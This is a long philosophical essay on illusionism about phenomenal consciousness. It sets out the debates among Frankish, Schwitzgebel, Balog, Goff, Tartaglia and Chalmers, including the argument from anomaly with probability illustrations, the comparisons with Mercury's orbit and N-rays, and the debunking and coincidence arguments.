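Schwitzgebel took up the challenge in 2016 in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*. He thinks we can't define phenomenal consciousness by breaking it into simpler concepts, or by its causal role, since philosophers disagree about whether it has one. Synonyms such as "qualia" don't help, because Frankish would ask the same question about them. Schwitzgebel therefore defines it by example, as you might explain "furniture" by listing tables, chairs and lamps as examples and doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners as counterexamples.

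His positive examples include the colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, the tune of "Happy Birthday" sung in your head, the fear you feel after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include your fingernails growing, your intestines absorbing fats, a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45, and your response to a picture flashed too briefly for you to see, even if it affects what you do later. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative examples lack. He thinks it "kind of smacks you in the face" once you consider the cases.

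Schwitzgebel assumes that one obvious category fits the examples and that its members have something important in common, so his definition would fail if they were a hodgepodge. He explicitly does not require experiences to be private, intrinsic, ineffable, non-physical or impossible to be wrong about. He also wants a definition to let us wonder, at least for a moment, how consciousness is related to the brain or to behaviour. Defining consciousness as a disposition to judge that one has felt experiences doesn't allow this, because snails presumably make no such judgements, yet we can still wonder whether there is something it is like to be a snail.

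Frankish accepted the definition. He thought Schwitzgebel had identified what theories of consciousness should be about, in terms neutral enough for realists and illusionists to share. For that reason, he said, the definition didn't meet his challenge, which was to find a notion too substantial for an illusionist to accept but free of everything that conflicts with physicalism. He thought Schwitzgebel's notion was not substantial. Illusionists agree that pains, dreams and mental images exist, that we can recognise them by introspection, and that they may have some feature in common. They think this feature consists in properties that dispose us to judge that the states have felt qualities in a richer sense.

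Frankish believes the richer sense comes from what he calls the phenomenality language game. People learn it by attending to how coffee smells or how a pain feels, wondering where the colour of an after-image is, imagining zombies, hearing that science places colours inside us, and being told that experiences are private and ineffable. Another realist, Jesse Prinz, argued that we learn words for experiences by pointing to examples, so if the examples share a physical nature, the words refer to that nature. Frankish replied that we can learn a word by pointing and still attach a description to it. If the description is badly wrong, he thinks continuing to use the word is misleading.

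Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, concludes that the dispute is mostly about words. If "phenomenal consciousness" means only that having a headache feels some way to a person and losing a hair doesn't, Niikawa thinks that nobody can reasonably doubt that it exists and that illusionists don't. If it means a feeling distinct from every physical and functional property, a physicalist has good reason to doubt that it exists, and realists can accept that the doubt is reasonable. Niikawa finds no meaning on which the two sides disagree about whether doubt is reasonable. Since the first meaning is the standard one, illusionists would have to say what they are adding to it.

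This seems right about much of the dispute, including whether diet qualia exist. If Schwitzgebel's examples are enough to fix the meaning of "phenomenal consciousness", then phenomenal consciousness exists, and Frankish is denying a theory of it. But at least one question doesn't look verbal. Suppose an animal has sensations and reacts to them but never represents its own states as felt. A realist can think there is a fact about whether its sensations hurt, even though its introspective abilities don't settle it. An illusionist thinks there is nothing more to find out once we know which states the animal has, which of them resemble ours and what they do. The two sides can agree on Schwitzgebel's examples and still disagree about whether there is this further fact.

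### Balog's case against illusionism

Balog thinks our reasons to believe in experience are stronger than our reasons for physicalism, so she would give up physicalism if she had to choose, but she doesn't think she has to. *The Abolition of Phenomena* sets out reasoning that dualists and illusionists largely share: zombies are conceivable, whatever is conceivable in this way is possible, and if zombies are possible and consciousness exists, physicalism is false. Dualists accept consciousness and so reject physicalism, and illusionists do the reverse. Balog denies that the conceivability of zombies shows they are possible. She finds it odd that illusionists will entertain the idea that consciousness is an illusion, but not the far more plausible idea that the link between conceivability and possibility is an illusion.

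Her point is effective against anyone who reaches illusionism by this route. But an illusionist can also argue from idleness, saying that felt qualities explain nothing and that simplicity counts against them. That argument doesn't depend on whether zombies are possible. To answer it, Balog has to rely on the claim that the brain process is the feeling.

Balog also argues from her account of phenomenal concepts. An illusion is possible only if a representation can occur without what it represents. When a person attends to a pain and thinks about it, she says, the pain is part of the thought, so the thought can't occur without it. "I am aware of this pain, but it doesn't exist" is then absurd, and we can know that without any scientific evidence. An illusionist may reply that the claim is not absurd in the language of neuroscience. Balog compares this with denying that water is H2O, which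 doesn't sound contradictory but states the same thing as denying that water is water.

Physicalists can defend this argument better than dualists can, because they and illusionists agree that there is a brain state for the thought to contain. But this agreement also limits what the argument can show. Frankish says illusionists might accept that our concepts represent sensory states by containing them. They would then agree that the contained state exists but deny that it is felt, and the structure of the concept doesn't settle whether it is felt.

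Balog also asks how we could have concepts of felt qualities if nothing has ever had one. We can form the concept of a unicorn by combining concepts of real things, but phenomenal concepts seem too simple for that. She thinks that either they miraculously refer to a rich range of qualities that don't exist, or they refer to nothing and are "mental junk". Frankish admits that he has no worked-out theory of what these concepts mean, but he suspects that they have more structure than we notice. People with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but no longer find them distressing, which suggests that our concept of pain has an emotional part that theirs may lack. He also argues that a concept can be useful while badly misrepresenting what it picks out. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks from one angle like a Penrose triangle, a solid that can't exist. The easiest way to identify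 objects of this kind is to check whether they look like the impossible triangle, and introspection might track complicated brain states in the same way. The example shows that such a misrepresentation could be useful, but it doesn't explain how we acquired a concept of felt redness, since we could have learned the concept of a triangle from real triangles.

### Physicalists who deny that anything is left over

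Some physicalists think that all this concedes too much. They expect an account of what the brain does to explain everything about consciousness. They deny that Mary lacks any factual knowledge in her room, and that we could conceive of zombies if we thought clearly enough. Many are functionalists, who say, as Shoemaker did, that a state with the full causal role of pain is a pain. They keep the word "consciousness" but deny that it refers to anything beyond such roles, so their view can be hard to tell from illusionism. Frankish wrote that if we knew everything about our sensory states, their effects and our access to them, we couldn't clearly imagine a creature that had them without an inner life like ours. Balog objected that this would make him a functionalist about what experience is like, and would remove the gap he had cited in favour of illusionism. Frankish replied that our present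 notion of what experience is like is not a functional one, but that we might come to replace it with one that is. This would no more show that felt qualities are real than finding out how a magician does a trick would show that the magic was real. A functionalist would say that we had found out what experience was all along.

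## Whether resistance to explanation is a sign of illusion, 2016 onwards

Physicalists who believe in felt experience can leave the explanatory gap open if they are content to live with it. Frankish writes in his 2016 essay that others "may prefer an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". Smart and Rey had started from the claim that we don't need something to explain what people say and do. One of Frankish's arguments starts from mysteriousness alone. He thinks that if felt qualities resist physical explanation, that is already a reason to believe that nothing has them.

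### Three responses to an anomaly

Frankish uses "anomaly" to mean something that seems radically inexplicable within our established scientific picture of the world. His example is psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. If someone seems to have this power, we could accept it as real and revise physics, perhaps by positing psychic forces. We could accept it as real but explain it by a known force, such as electromagnetism. Or we could conclude that the person is using a trick and try to find out how it works.

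Frankish sorts theories of consciousness into three groups. Radical realists, including dualists, think that consciousness is real and that science needs major additions to explain it. Conservative realists, including most physicalists, think that it is real and that science can explain it with roughly the resources it has. Illusionists agree with dualists that felt qualities don't fit into physical science, and with physicalists that science needs no major revision. They can hold both views because they deny that felt qualities exist.

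Hardly anyone believes in psychokinesis, so the example favours the third response before the argument has begun. To justify that response for consciousness, Frankish appeals to a presumption against making radical changes to our theories when modest ones will do. He thinks this presumption is especially strong when the pressure for change comes from introspection, a source peculiar to ourselves. Introspection might show us a part of reality that science cannot reach, but it might also distort our view of the reality that science describes. Dennett went further in a comment on the essay, calling illusionism the default theory. He thought we should thoroughly explore the mundane possibility of illusion before turning to exotic theories, especially ones that make few predictions.

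Frankish's other reason for conservatism is that we ordinarily think feelings entice us, warn us and move us to act. Non-physical feelings could not have these effects if the physical world is causally closed, and psychologists and neuroscientists have found no independent need for exotic physical processes. An illusionist can say that our representations of feelings have these effects. Frankish first wrote that felt qualities themselves have power over us as objects of thought, much as stories do. After Rey objected, Frankish agreed that only the representations have effects.

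Conservatism about science counts against dualism, but it doesn't favor illusionism over physicalist realism, since both leave science as it is. Against physicalist realism, Frankish argues both that the view collapses into illusionism and that the resistance of phenomenal consciousness to explanation is evidence that it is illusory.

### The argument from anomaly

With its steps separated, the argument in Frankish's essay runs:

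1. If a property resists physical explanation, or if we can detect it only from one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory.
2. Felt qualities resist physical explanation, and each person can detect only their own.
3. People can think about, remember or report a felt quality only if they represent it mentally.
4. Representations can be wrong, and we have no introspective way of checking the ones that introspection gives us.
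5. So, for all we know, we are wrong to think that our experiences have felt qualities.
6. Since illusion would best explain the anomaly, we should conclude that we are wrong.

The last step is an abductive inference, which goes from a fact to its best explanation. Frankish says that if there is "even a remote possibility" that we are mistaken about phenomenal consciousness, there is a strong abductive case that we are.

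Derk Pereboom supports the fourth step by comparing introspection with vision. Vision arguably represents objects as having colour qualities that resemble our sensations, but objects have no such qualities. Introspection may misrepresent our experiences in a similar way. Pereboom suggests that we find this harder to believe because we can check vision by moving around or using instruments, but can't check introspection that way. Frankish adds that the qualities don't show up when we look at our brain states from outside. This is weak evidence, though, because a dualist doesn't expect a scanner to show felt qualities, and a physicalist such as Balog thinks that it shows them in a form we don't recognise.

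The third step is meant to block the reply that we cannot be wrong about our own experiences. Realists who believe in acquaintance reject this step. Martine Nida-Rümelin, who rejects physicalism, accepts nearly everything else in the argument. According to Frankish, she agrees that consciousness does not fit the standard scientific picture and that theoretical considerations would favour illusionism if it could be true. But she thinks it cannot be true, because being aware of an experience is the same as having it. If she is right, we cannot be mistaken about our experiences, so the anomaly cannot make a mistake likely. Frankish replies that the sense of being directly aware of experience is part of the illusion.

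### What a remote possibility can support

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they are wrong about having felt experiences, so the odds of illusion are 1 to 99. If consciousness is 10 times likelier to resist explanation if illusionism is true than if realism is true, the odds become 10 to 99, and the chance of illusion rises to about 9 per cent. Illusion becomes more likely than not only if this resistance is more than 99 times likelier on illusionism. Since no probability is higher than 1, the chance that real consciousness would resist explanation must then be less than about 1 per cent.

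| Chance of illusion before considering the anomaly | How many times likelier the anomaly must be on illusionism for illusion to be the better bet | Chance of illusion afterwards if the anomaly is 10 times likelier on illusionism |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 9 | 53% |
| 1% | More than 99 | 9% |
| 0.1% | More than 999 | 1% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

A remote possibility of illusion is therefore not enough by itself. Frankish gives no figures, and his conclusion depends on the anomaly being far more likely if consciousness is an illusion than if it is real. The initial probability of illusion must also be set without considering the anomaly. Someone who allows a 1 per cent chance of illusion only because they have read about the hard problem would be counting the same evidence twice if they then raised that figure because of the anomaly.

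How likely the anomaly is if realism is true depends on the kind of realism. If property dualism is true, we should expect physical explanations of experience to fail, because experience isn't physical. A dualist such as Chalmers therefore takes the same anomaly as evidence against physicalism. Frankish says that the explanatory gap and the conceivability of zombies give "equal or greater support" to illusionism. If the support is equal, the anomaly can't help us choose between illusionism and dualism. Balog also expects the anomaly, because she thinks the way we form concepts of our experiences guarantees that we will be puzzled by how they fit in with the brain, whether or not physicalism is true. The anomaly counts mainly against realists who expected science to explain consciousness in the ordinary way.

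Frankish's inference can still work for someone who starts out thinking illusionism unlikely, provided they think the other views that predict the anomaly are even less likely. Suppose someone gives illusionism a probability of 1 per cent, dualism 0.5 per cent, and the remaining 98.5 per cent to a kind of physicalist realism on which consciousness would have an ordinary explanation. Suppose also that the anomaly is certain on the first two views and impossible on the third. Accepting the anomaly then rules out the third view, and the probability of illusionism rises to 1/1.5, or about 67 per cent. If they had started with 5 per cent for dualism, it would rise only to 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

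Conservatism is meant to justify starting with less confidence in dualism than in illusionism. Balog, who would give up physicalism before she gave up experience, would start with more confidence in dualism. The anomaly cannot settle this disagreement, because they disagree about how confident to be in each view before considering the anomaly.

The example also assumes that if consciousness had an ordinary explanation, we would have found it by now. Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, objects that a thing is anomalous only relative to the science of the day, which changes, so inferring illusion from anomaly is an argument from ignorance. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance that we would still have no explanation even if there is an ordinary one to find. Physicalist realism then keeps 5 per cent of its 98.5, or about 4.9, and the chance of illusion falls from 67 per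 cent to about 16 per cent (1 divided by the sum of 1, 0.5 and 4.9).

The philosopher Tom Clark makes a similar objection in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an online exchange with Frankish. Clark reduces Frankish's reasoning to two premises, that physicalism is probably true and that it cannot account for felt qualities. He thinks both are open to question and that waiting would be more conservative. He notes that some physicalists with theories much like Frankish's admit that their explanations are incomplete without concluding that there is nothing to explain. Frankish replies that he can't see how such theories could ever explain felt qualities, but he can see how they might explain our belief in them. This is a stronger claim than saying that nobody has succeeded yet. The best support for it is Chalmers's argument that physical accounts explain only structure and function. But the same argument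 gives anyone who accepts it a reason to consider dualism.

So far we have treated the anomaly as certain if illusionism is true. Jesse Prinz, a physicalist realist, doubted that illusionism removes the difficulty, since the illusion might be as hard to explain as consciousness. Frankish answered with a rule from stage magic, that faking an effect is easier than producing it, and the more magical the effect looks, the greater the advantage of faking it. The rule is reliable for conjuring tricks partly because we know a good deal about audiences and sleight of hand. It gives us a reason to look for a trick in the brain, but Frankish conceded in 2016 that illusionists could offer only vague sketches of how the trick might work.

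### Mercury and N-rays

Some scientific anomalies have turned out to be real and others have not. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the perihelion of Mercury, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, moves slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. After he accounted for the pull of the other planets, about 38 arcseconds a century remained unexplained. Simon Newcomb later corrected this to 43. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so the unexplained movement alone would carry the perihelion once round the sun in about three million years.

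Le Verrier responded conservatively. He had explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by positing an unseen planet, and astronomers had then found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He now proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. Several observers reported seeing a planet there, which they called Vulcan, but nobody could confirm it. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the 43 arcseconds from his new theory of gravity, without adjusting the theory to fit.

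In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected it by eye, as a slight brightening of a faint light in a dark room. Other French scientists reported the same effect, but many physicists abroad could not see it. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and, during a demonstration, secretly removed the prism needed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer went on reporting the spectrum as before.

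Mercury's motion conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, then the most successful theory in science, whereas N-rays, announced eight years after the discovery of X-rays, looked like one more kind of radiation. If we had judged only by how badly each fitted with physics, we would have dismissed Mercury's motion as the illusion and accepted N-rays, which did not exist. Conservatism was no more reliable, since it led Le Verrier first to Neptune and then to Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. It is a reasonable rule about what to try first, and Frankish can accept that other evidence may overrule it.

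The evidence for the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit depended on the discrepancy itself. Astronomers had timed Mercury's passages across the sun for about 150 years, and different people could calculate it from the records. Wood showed that the reports of N-rays, by contrast, did not depend on the rays.

As with N-rays, the only detector of felt experience is a human being who reports it. But experiences are often vivid, and nearly everyone who considers the matter reports having them, so nobody is in the position of the physicists abroad who looked for N-rays and saw nothing. Frankish can reply that an illusion built into everyone's brain would also be vivid and universal, and that it would persist in people who no longer believed in it, as visual illusions do. Something like Wood's test would help to decide between these views, but nobody can remove a person's experience, leave their brain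 as it was and find out whether the reports continue. Dualists who accept causal closure already believe that the reports would continue, and the argument that consciousness plays no part in producing our beliefs about it starts from that claim.

Some illusionists, including François Kammerer, have compared rejecting felt qualities to Einstein's rejection of the common-sense idea that two distant events are either simultaneous or not. Loginov (2024), in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, finds the comparison too generous. Einstein's theory made specific predictions that observers later confirmed, and it shaped other scientists' work, while illusionism has done nothing comparable. Loginov allows that one could prefer a theory for its simplicity alone, but doubts that simplicity clearly favours illusionism. The lack of predictions is a fair criticism, although it applies to most forms of dualism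 too.

### Whether a private thing can be an anomaly

Nobody can inspect the felt quality of another person's pain, and Frankish sees this privacy as part of the case for illusion. According to Loginov, he argued in a 2021 lecture that privacy sets consciousness apart from all the other strange things in nature. People can observe ball lightning together, and they can infer dark matter from what they observe together. Felt qualities, as realists conceive of them, are neither publicly observable nor posited to explain public observations.

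A realist can use this point against illusionism. When investigators expose a psychic, they find public evidence that conflicts with what the audience thought it saw, but no public evidence could conflict with a felt quality in this way. If felt qualities are real and private, we should expect them to be absent from public view. So the half of the first step in Frankish's argument that concerns things we can detect from only one perspective seems to give illusionism little support against a realist who expects privacy. But privacy also means that nobody can corroborate what a person finds by introspection, so the realist loses the kind of evidence that vindicated the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

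Clark thinks the comparison with psychokinesis fails for another reason. In his view, we describe experiences as having felt qualities before we have any theory about them, rather than positing the qualities and then failing to fit them into science. He finds it hard to see why we would describe them this way if nothing like a quality had ever appeared to us. Frankish replies in *Phenomenal Consciousness* that what comes before inquiry is our belief in the qualities, and that the belief may be false. He compares the case to a picture of a spiral that seems to turn when you look at it, although nothing is turning in the picture or in your mind or brain.

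The spiral shows that we can represent a feature that nothing present has. It is less useful against a realist who says that there is still something it is like to see the spiral as turning. Karak makes this objection, arguing that an illusion has to seem some way to someone and that illusionists set out to deny this seeming. Frankish answers that an experience seems greenish when introspection represents it as greenish, and that the representation need not be felt. They disagree about whether there is anything more to seeming than this, so neither the objection nor the answer gives the other side a reason to change its view.

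### Conflicting with science and adding to it

Goff (2016), in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, argues that Frankish conflates two senses of "anomalous". A claim is anomalous by inconsistency if it conflicts with what we know from observation and experiment, like the claim that the world is less than ten thousand years old. It is anomalous by irreducibility if it goes beyond what observation and experiment require us to believe, like the claim that there is a God who never intervenes. Psychokinesis through unknown forces would be anomalous in the first sense if objects moved when known physics implied they should stay still.

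Goff denies that consciousness conflicts with science. Paul Churchland argued that anything non-physical that moved matter would violate the conservation of energy. Goff replies, following Papineau, that conservation does not determine which forces exist, only that they must return whatever energy they take. A better argument appeals to causal closure, which seems to leave non-physical feelings with no causal role. Goff thinks that philosophers state this principle much more often than they defend it, and that realism about consciousness is compatible with it.

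Goff tries to reconcile the two with Russellian monism, which draws on work by Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington in the 1920s. On this view, experience, or something like it, is the intrinsic nature of the things whose causes and effects physics describes. For example, hunger might always go with stimulation of one part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. A neuroscientist could describe what this stimulation consists of and its causes and effects. Goff suggests that the feeling of hunger may be the intrinsic nature of the state that has those causes and effects. The feeling would then make people look for food, and no physical law would have to change.

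Consciousness would still be an addition to what science requires, but Goff sees nothing wrong with that. He thinks we should believe in whatever we have good reason to believe in, and that introspection gives us a reason to believe in pains just as sight gives us a reason to believe in tables. Introspection can mislead us, but so can sight, and we don't reject sight for that reason. Similarly, Roelofs (2021) holds in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?* that panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of nature, is not a scientific hypothesis but does not conflict with science.

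Goff suspects that illusionists are impressed by the success of science and conclude that only public observation and experiment can tell us what exists. He points out that Galileo made physics mathematical by setting colours, tastes and smells aside as belonging to the soul. The success of a method that leaves out sensory qualities is not evidence that they don't exist. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the success of physics, but it is less effective against an illusionist who points to the brain sciences, which do study how people come to see colours and talk about them.

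Frankish conceded that Russellian monism need not be strictly inconsistent with science, but he objected that it explains nothing. Because it makes no predictions about how physical things behave, it adds "a fifth wheel" whose only function is to support our conviction that we have felt experiences. Its data are also private episodes, which people cannot compare with one another's or reliably with their own past ones. He allowed that we might fall back on such a view if every attempt to explain consciousness within ordinary science failed.

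The concession weakens the comparison with psychokinesis. We dismiss psychic forces partly because accepting them would mean giving up physics that we have good reason to believe, and Russellian monism doesn't require giving up any physics. The remaining objection to it is simplicity, but simplicity is a reason to reject something only if we have no other reason to believe in it. Goff thinks introspection gives us such a reason. He added that it can do so even if it is fallible, since we are not certain of our data in other fields either. Frankish agreed, and said that illusionists would be happy to argue on that basis. A realist who takes this line grants that we could be mistaken, as the argument from anomaly requires, and then has to say how unlikely the mistake is.

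Some realists expect consciousness to make a difference that physicists could detect. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) endorses William James's argument that consciousness must have effects, since our feelings are so well suited to our survival. The paper holds that this argument and the arguments for dualism and panpsychism all suggest new laws governing how matter behaves, whereas illusionism and epiphenomenalism suggest none. It cites a proposal to look for deviations from quantum theory on a quantum computer. If physicists found deviations that went with consciousness, they would have a public anomaly like the one in Mercury's orbit, and illusionists would have to explain it. If they found none, this would count against theories that posit new laws but not against Goff's, which keeps the existing ones. The paper's author admits to still struggling even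 to sketch a theory in which consciousness has effects and its fit with our needs makes sense.

### Illusion without physicalism

Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that felt qualities are an illusion, but in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* he argues that this is a reason to doubt physicalism. People built up the physical picture of the world by drawing conclusions from their experiences. If those experiences are radically misleading, the picture is in doubt too, just as Egyptologists would have to rethink ancient Egypt if a book central to their subject turned out to be worthless. Physicalists say that evolution gave us the illusion, but evolution favours what helps creatures survive, whether or not it is accurate.

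Tartaglia also argues that physicalist illusionism leaves our judgements about experience without any rational basis. Someone who closes their eyes and seems to see a vivid red patch is strongly inclined to judge that there is one. If there is no such patch, and nothing like it in the brain, the inclination has a cause but the person has no evidence for the judgement. He compares this to Tourette's syndrome, in which people can't help making certain utterances.

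Tartaglia's alternative starts from dreams. Suppose you wonder, in a dream, whether your experiences are states of your brain. The brain in the dream isn't real, so your experiences can't be states of it. Whatever reality they have belongs to the world in which you are asleep. Tartaglia suggests that, similarly, what we misrepresent as conscious experience in waking life belongs to a reality beyond the space and time that science describes. We can say almost nothing about this reality except that it exists. Scientists can ignore it because it requires no change in their theories.

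Tartaglia's objection threatens the argument from anomaly in particular. Consciousness counts as anomalous because it doesn't fit the scientific picture, so an illusion that discredited that picture would also discredit the standard for calling consciousness anomalous. Frankish answers that the illusion is much narrower than Tartaglia supposes. If red is a way surfaces reflect light, a person can be right that they are seeing a red postbox even though they are wrong that the experience has a reddish feel. Our senses evolved to track such properties, and scientists have learned to correct the senses' errors.

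Frankish seems to be right about this. To time Mercury's passage across the sun, an astronomer needs eyes that respond to a small dark spot and some way of recording when it appears, and illusionists deny neither. A perceptual system can represent planets accurately while misrepresenting itself. Tartaglia does show that someone can infer illusion from anomaly without being a physicalist. But his account posits a reality outside space and time about which nobody can say anything substantive, so it is hard to see how conservatism could be a reason to prefer it to dualism.

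## Arguments that explain the belief away, 2018 to 2020

Explaining why people find consciousness so hard to explain may not require explaining consciousness itself. In 2018 Chalmers named this task the meta-problem. Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is something people do with their brains and mouths, so the meta-problem is strictly one of the problems he had called easy. Chalmers wants an explanation in topic-neutral terms, which describe what happens in the brain and leave open whether anyone has experiences. So he would not accept the answer that people find consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling and they notice this. The explanation should cover phenomenal intuitions, his term for dispositions to judge and say things about consciousness, whether or not anything felt goes with them.

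Illusionists generally expect an explanation of our belief in consciousness to show that consciousness is an illusion. Chalmers noticed that many of them accepted both that the belief can be explained and that consciousness is an illusion, but had said little about how to get from the first claim to the second. He set out two arguments that might connect them, a debunking argument and a coincidence argument. He later devoted an article to such arguments, *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020), as part of his replies to commentators. He isn't an illusionist, but he thinks the worry about coincidence is a real challenge for realists.

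### The debunking principle

A debunking argument starts from how people come to hold certain beliefs and concludes that the beliefs are not justified. The version about consciousness is short:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If our beliefs about a thing have an explanation independent of that thing, they are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

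The second premise rests on the idea that if a thing has nothing to do with why we believe in it, we would have believed in it whether or not it existed, so we are right only by luck. Frankish had argued in his 2016 essay that if causes unconnected with a thing fully explain people's beliefs about it, we have reason to discount those beliefs and to regard the thing as illusory. The step from discounting the beliefs to regarding the thing as illusory also needs the rule of simplicity.

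In 2018 the first premise was a prediction, because nobody had fully explained what people say about consciousness. Frankish presented illusionism partly as a policy for this situation. He thought that while neuroscience is still rudimentary, we should not trust our strong intuition that felt qualities are real, and should pursue research that treats them as illusory. Some philosophers might deny that a topic-neutral explanation exists, but Chalmers doesn't want to rest his case on that. He accepts that human behaviour has physical causes and expects that someone could in principle explain our talk about consciousness.

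The second premise would apply to any subject, so we can test it on religious belief. A psychologist might explain this belief by people's insecurity, which might have led them to believe in a god whether or not there was one. This makes the premise look attractive. But a believer can reply that God made people insecure so that they would look for God. The psychologist's explanation would then be correct without mentioning God, even though the belief depended on God. The atheist has to add that the causes of religious belief do not depend on any god, which psychology alone cannot show.

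Philosophers have used debunking arguments about morality to reach two different conclusions. Richard Joyce argued in 2006 that our moral beliefs are unjustified because evolutionary pressures produced them. For instance, parents who think they ought to look after their children will tend to have more surviving children, so we would expect this belief to be common whether or not there is an objective truth about what parents ought to do. In the same year Sharon Street argued that our moral beliefs would be unreliable if there were objective moral truths, and she took this as a reason to reject such truths. A physicalist can use the debunking argument about consciousness in Street's way, saying that our beliefs about experience would be unjustified if experience were non-physical, and that this is a reason to think it is physical.

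Some moral realists answer that evolution favoured beliefs that helped us survive, and that survival is good, so it is no accident that many of our moral beliefs are true. This reply uses one moral belief, that survival is good, to support the others. Dualists are in a similar position if they say that laws of nature connect experiences with the brain processes behind our reports of them. The only evidence for such laws comes from people who trust their own experience, and the debunker says that trust is unjustified.

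Mathematics is the hardest case for the principle. Numbers don't cause anything, so we explain people's belief that 7 is prime by citing teachers, textbooks and practice at division. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the belief is unjustified. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1973 that if knowing about a thing requires being affected by it, it is hard to see how we know anything about numbers. Hartry Field later restated the problem without that requirement, asking what could explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the facts about numbers so well.

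One could answer that 7 is necessarily prime, so we could not have the same belief and be wrong. The debunker would then have to limit the principle to things that could have been otherwise. Dualists think experience is one of those things, because they think zombies are possible. One could also answer that our arithmetical beliefs do depend on arithmetic, since anyone who tries to share seven sweets equally between two children will have one left over, whatever their teachers told them. On this answer, the principle survives because a thing can shape our beliefs without being one of their causes. A debunker therefore has to say what it means for an explanation to be independent of a thing.

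### The belief that there is a table

Chalmers illustrates the possible meanings with someone's belief that there is a table in front of them. An explanation of this belief might describe only activity in the person's visual system, without mentioning a table. The same activity could occur without a table, for instance if a surgeon were stimulating their brain. But if a table in fact caused the activity, the explanation doesn't undermine the belief. Another explanation, in the language of physics, might mention only particles and the light they reflect. That doesn't undermine the belief either, because the particles make up the table.

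It would be different if a hypnotist had told the person that there was a table in the next room. The suggestion isn't an effect of any table or part of one, so if there is a table there, the person is right only by luck.

| Explanation of the belief that there is a table | Does it mention the table? | Could it hold if there were no table? | Connection between the table and what it cites | Does it undermine the belief? |
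|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in the person's visual system | No | Yes | The table causes the activity | No |
| Particles and the light they reflect | No | No | The particles make up the table | No |
| A hypnotist's suggestion | No | Yes | None | Yes |

An explanation of a belief can be independent of the thing believed in because it doesn't mention the thing, or because it could hold without the thing. Neither is enough to debunk the belief. An explanation is causally independent of the thing if the thing plays no causal role in the processes the explanation cites, and constitutively independent if the thing neither makes up those processes nor consists of them. Chalmers suggests that the debunking principle is plausible only if the explanation is both causally and constitutively independent.

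A solution to the meta-problem would, by definition, explain our intuitions about consciousness without mentioning it. If zombies are possible, the explanation could also hold without consciousness. But this doesn't make the explanation independent of consciousness in the causal and constitutive senses that the principle requires. The debunking argument therefore fails unless someone can show that experience neither causes nor makes up the processes that produce our beliefs. Epiphenomenalists already accept that it does neither, so the argument especially threatens them. Physicalist realists say that experience consists of those processes, as a table consists of its particles. If they are right, the argument has no force against them.

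Chalmers offers dualists two other replies, which draw on his earlier work. The first is that if an experience is part of a belief about it, the belief can't be fully explained independently of the experience, and a topic-neutral account explains only the intuition. The second is that if acquaintance with the experience justifies the belief, the brain processes that produce our intuitions don't undermine that justification as long as they don't interfere with acquaintance.

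### The coincidence argument

Chalmers thinks that any of these replies can block the debunking argument but that they leave "some discomfort in the vicinity". He turns the discomfort into a second argument:

1. Our phenomenal intuitions have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation and are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence that they are correct.
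4. So they are not correct.

The argument concerns intuitions, which are dispositions to judge and speak. A zombie has those too, so it doesn't help to reply that beliefs about experience contain experience. Nor does it help to reply that acquaintance provides justification, because the argument isn't about justification. Even if a person is fully justified in believing that they are in pain, we can still ask why their brain makes them say so exactly when they are.

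Chalmers credits earlier versions of this argument to Jerome Shaffer (1964), Noa Latham (1998) and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Shaffer directed his at the view that mental and physical events run in step without affecting each other. In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that Chalmers needs both a "mysterious redness of red", which is beyond physics and has no effects, and a completely separate physical reason why Chalmers writes about it. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would need both, and objected that what Chalmers writes would then be true only by a miracle. He compared the view to saying that fires release phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, but that phlogiston has no detectable effects, so something else must explain why fire melts snow. He found Descartes's view that the soul moves the body simpler, though he did not endorse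 it.

He also imagined aliens who leave you a black box that never seems to do anything. The box still has an effect, because you can see it. The aliens have left a second box in your living room that really has no effects, so you have no idea it is there. Similarly, if you attend to your own awareness and say aloud "I am aware that I am aware", your awareness seems to have affected your lips.

*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes a related step in Yudkowsky's case, the claim that beings without felt qualities would be extraordinarily unlikely to discuss them at length. If that claim were true, someone who knew every physical fact could infer from our conversation that we almost certainly have such qualities. The essay argues that beings without them would talk about the redness of red anyway. This blocks Yudkowsky's inference from what people say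 to what they feel, but it also grants most of what a debunker wants to show, that people would say the same things whether or not they felt anything.

The coincidence argument now depends entirely on its third premise, and we have no independent check on whether people's intuitions match their experiences. Suppose someone gives dualism and illusionism an equal chance, and thinks that if dualism is true, only one in ten of the possible laws connecting brains with experience would give people the experiences they say they have. What people say is equally likely in all these cases, so if it is the only evidence, the chance that our intuitions are correct is half of one in ten, or 5 per cent. The figure of one in ten is made up, and nobody knows how to count possible laws, but any low figure would give a similar result.

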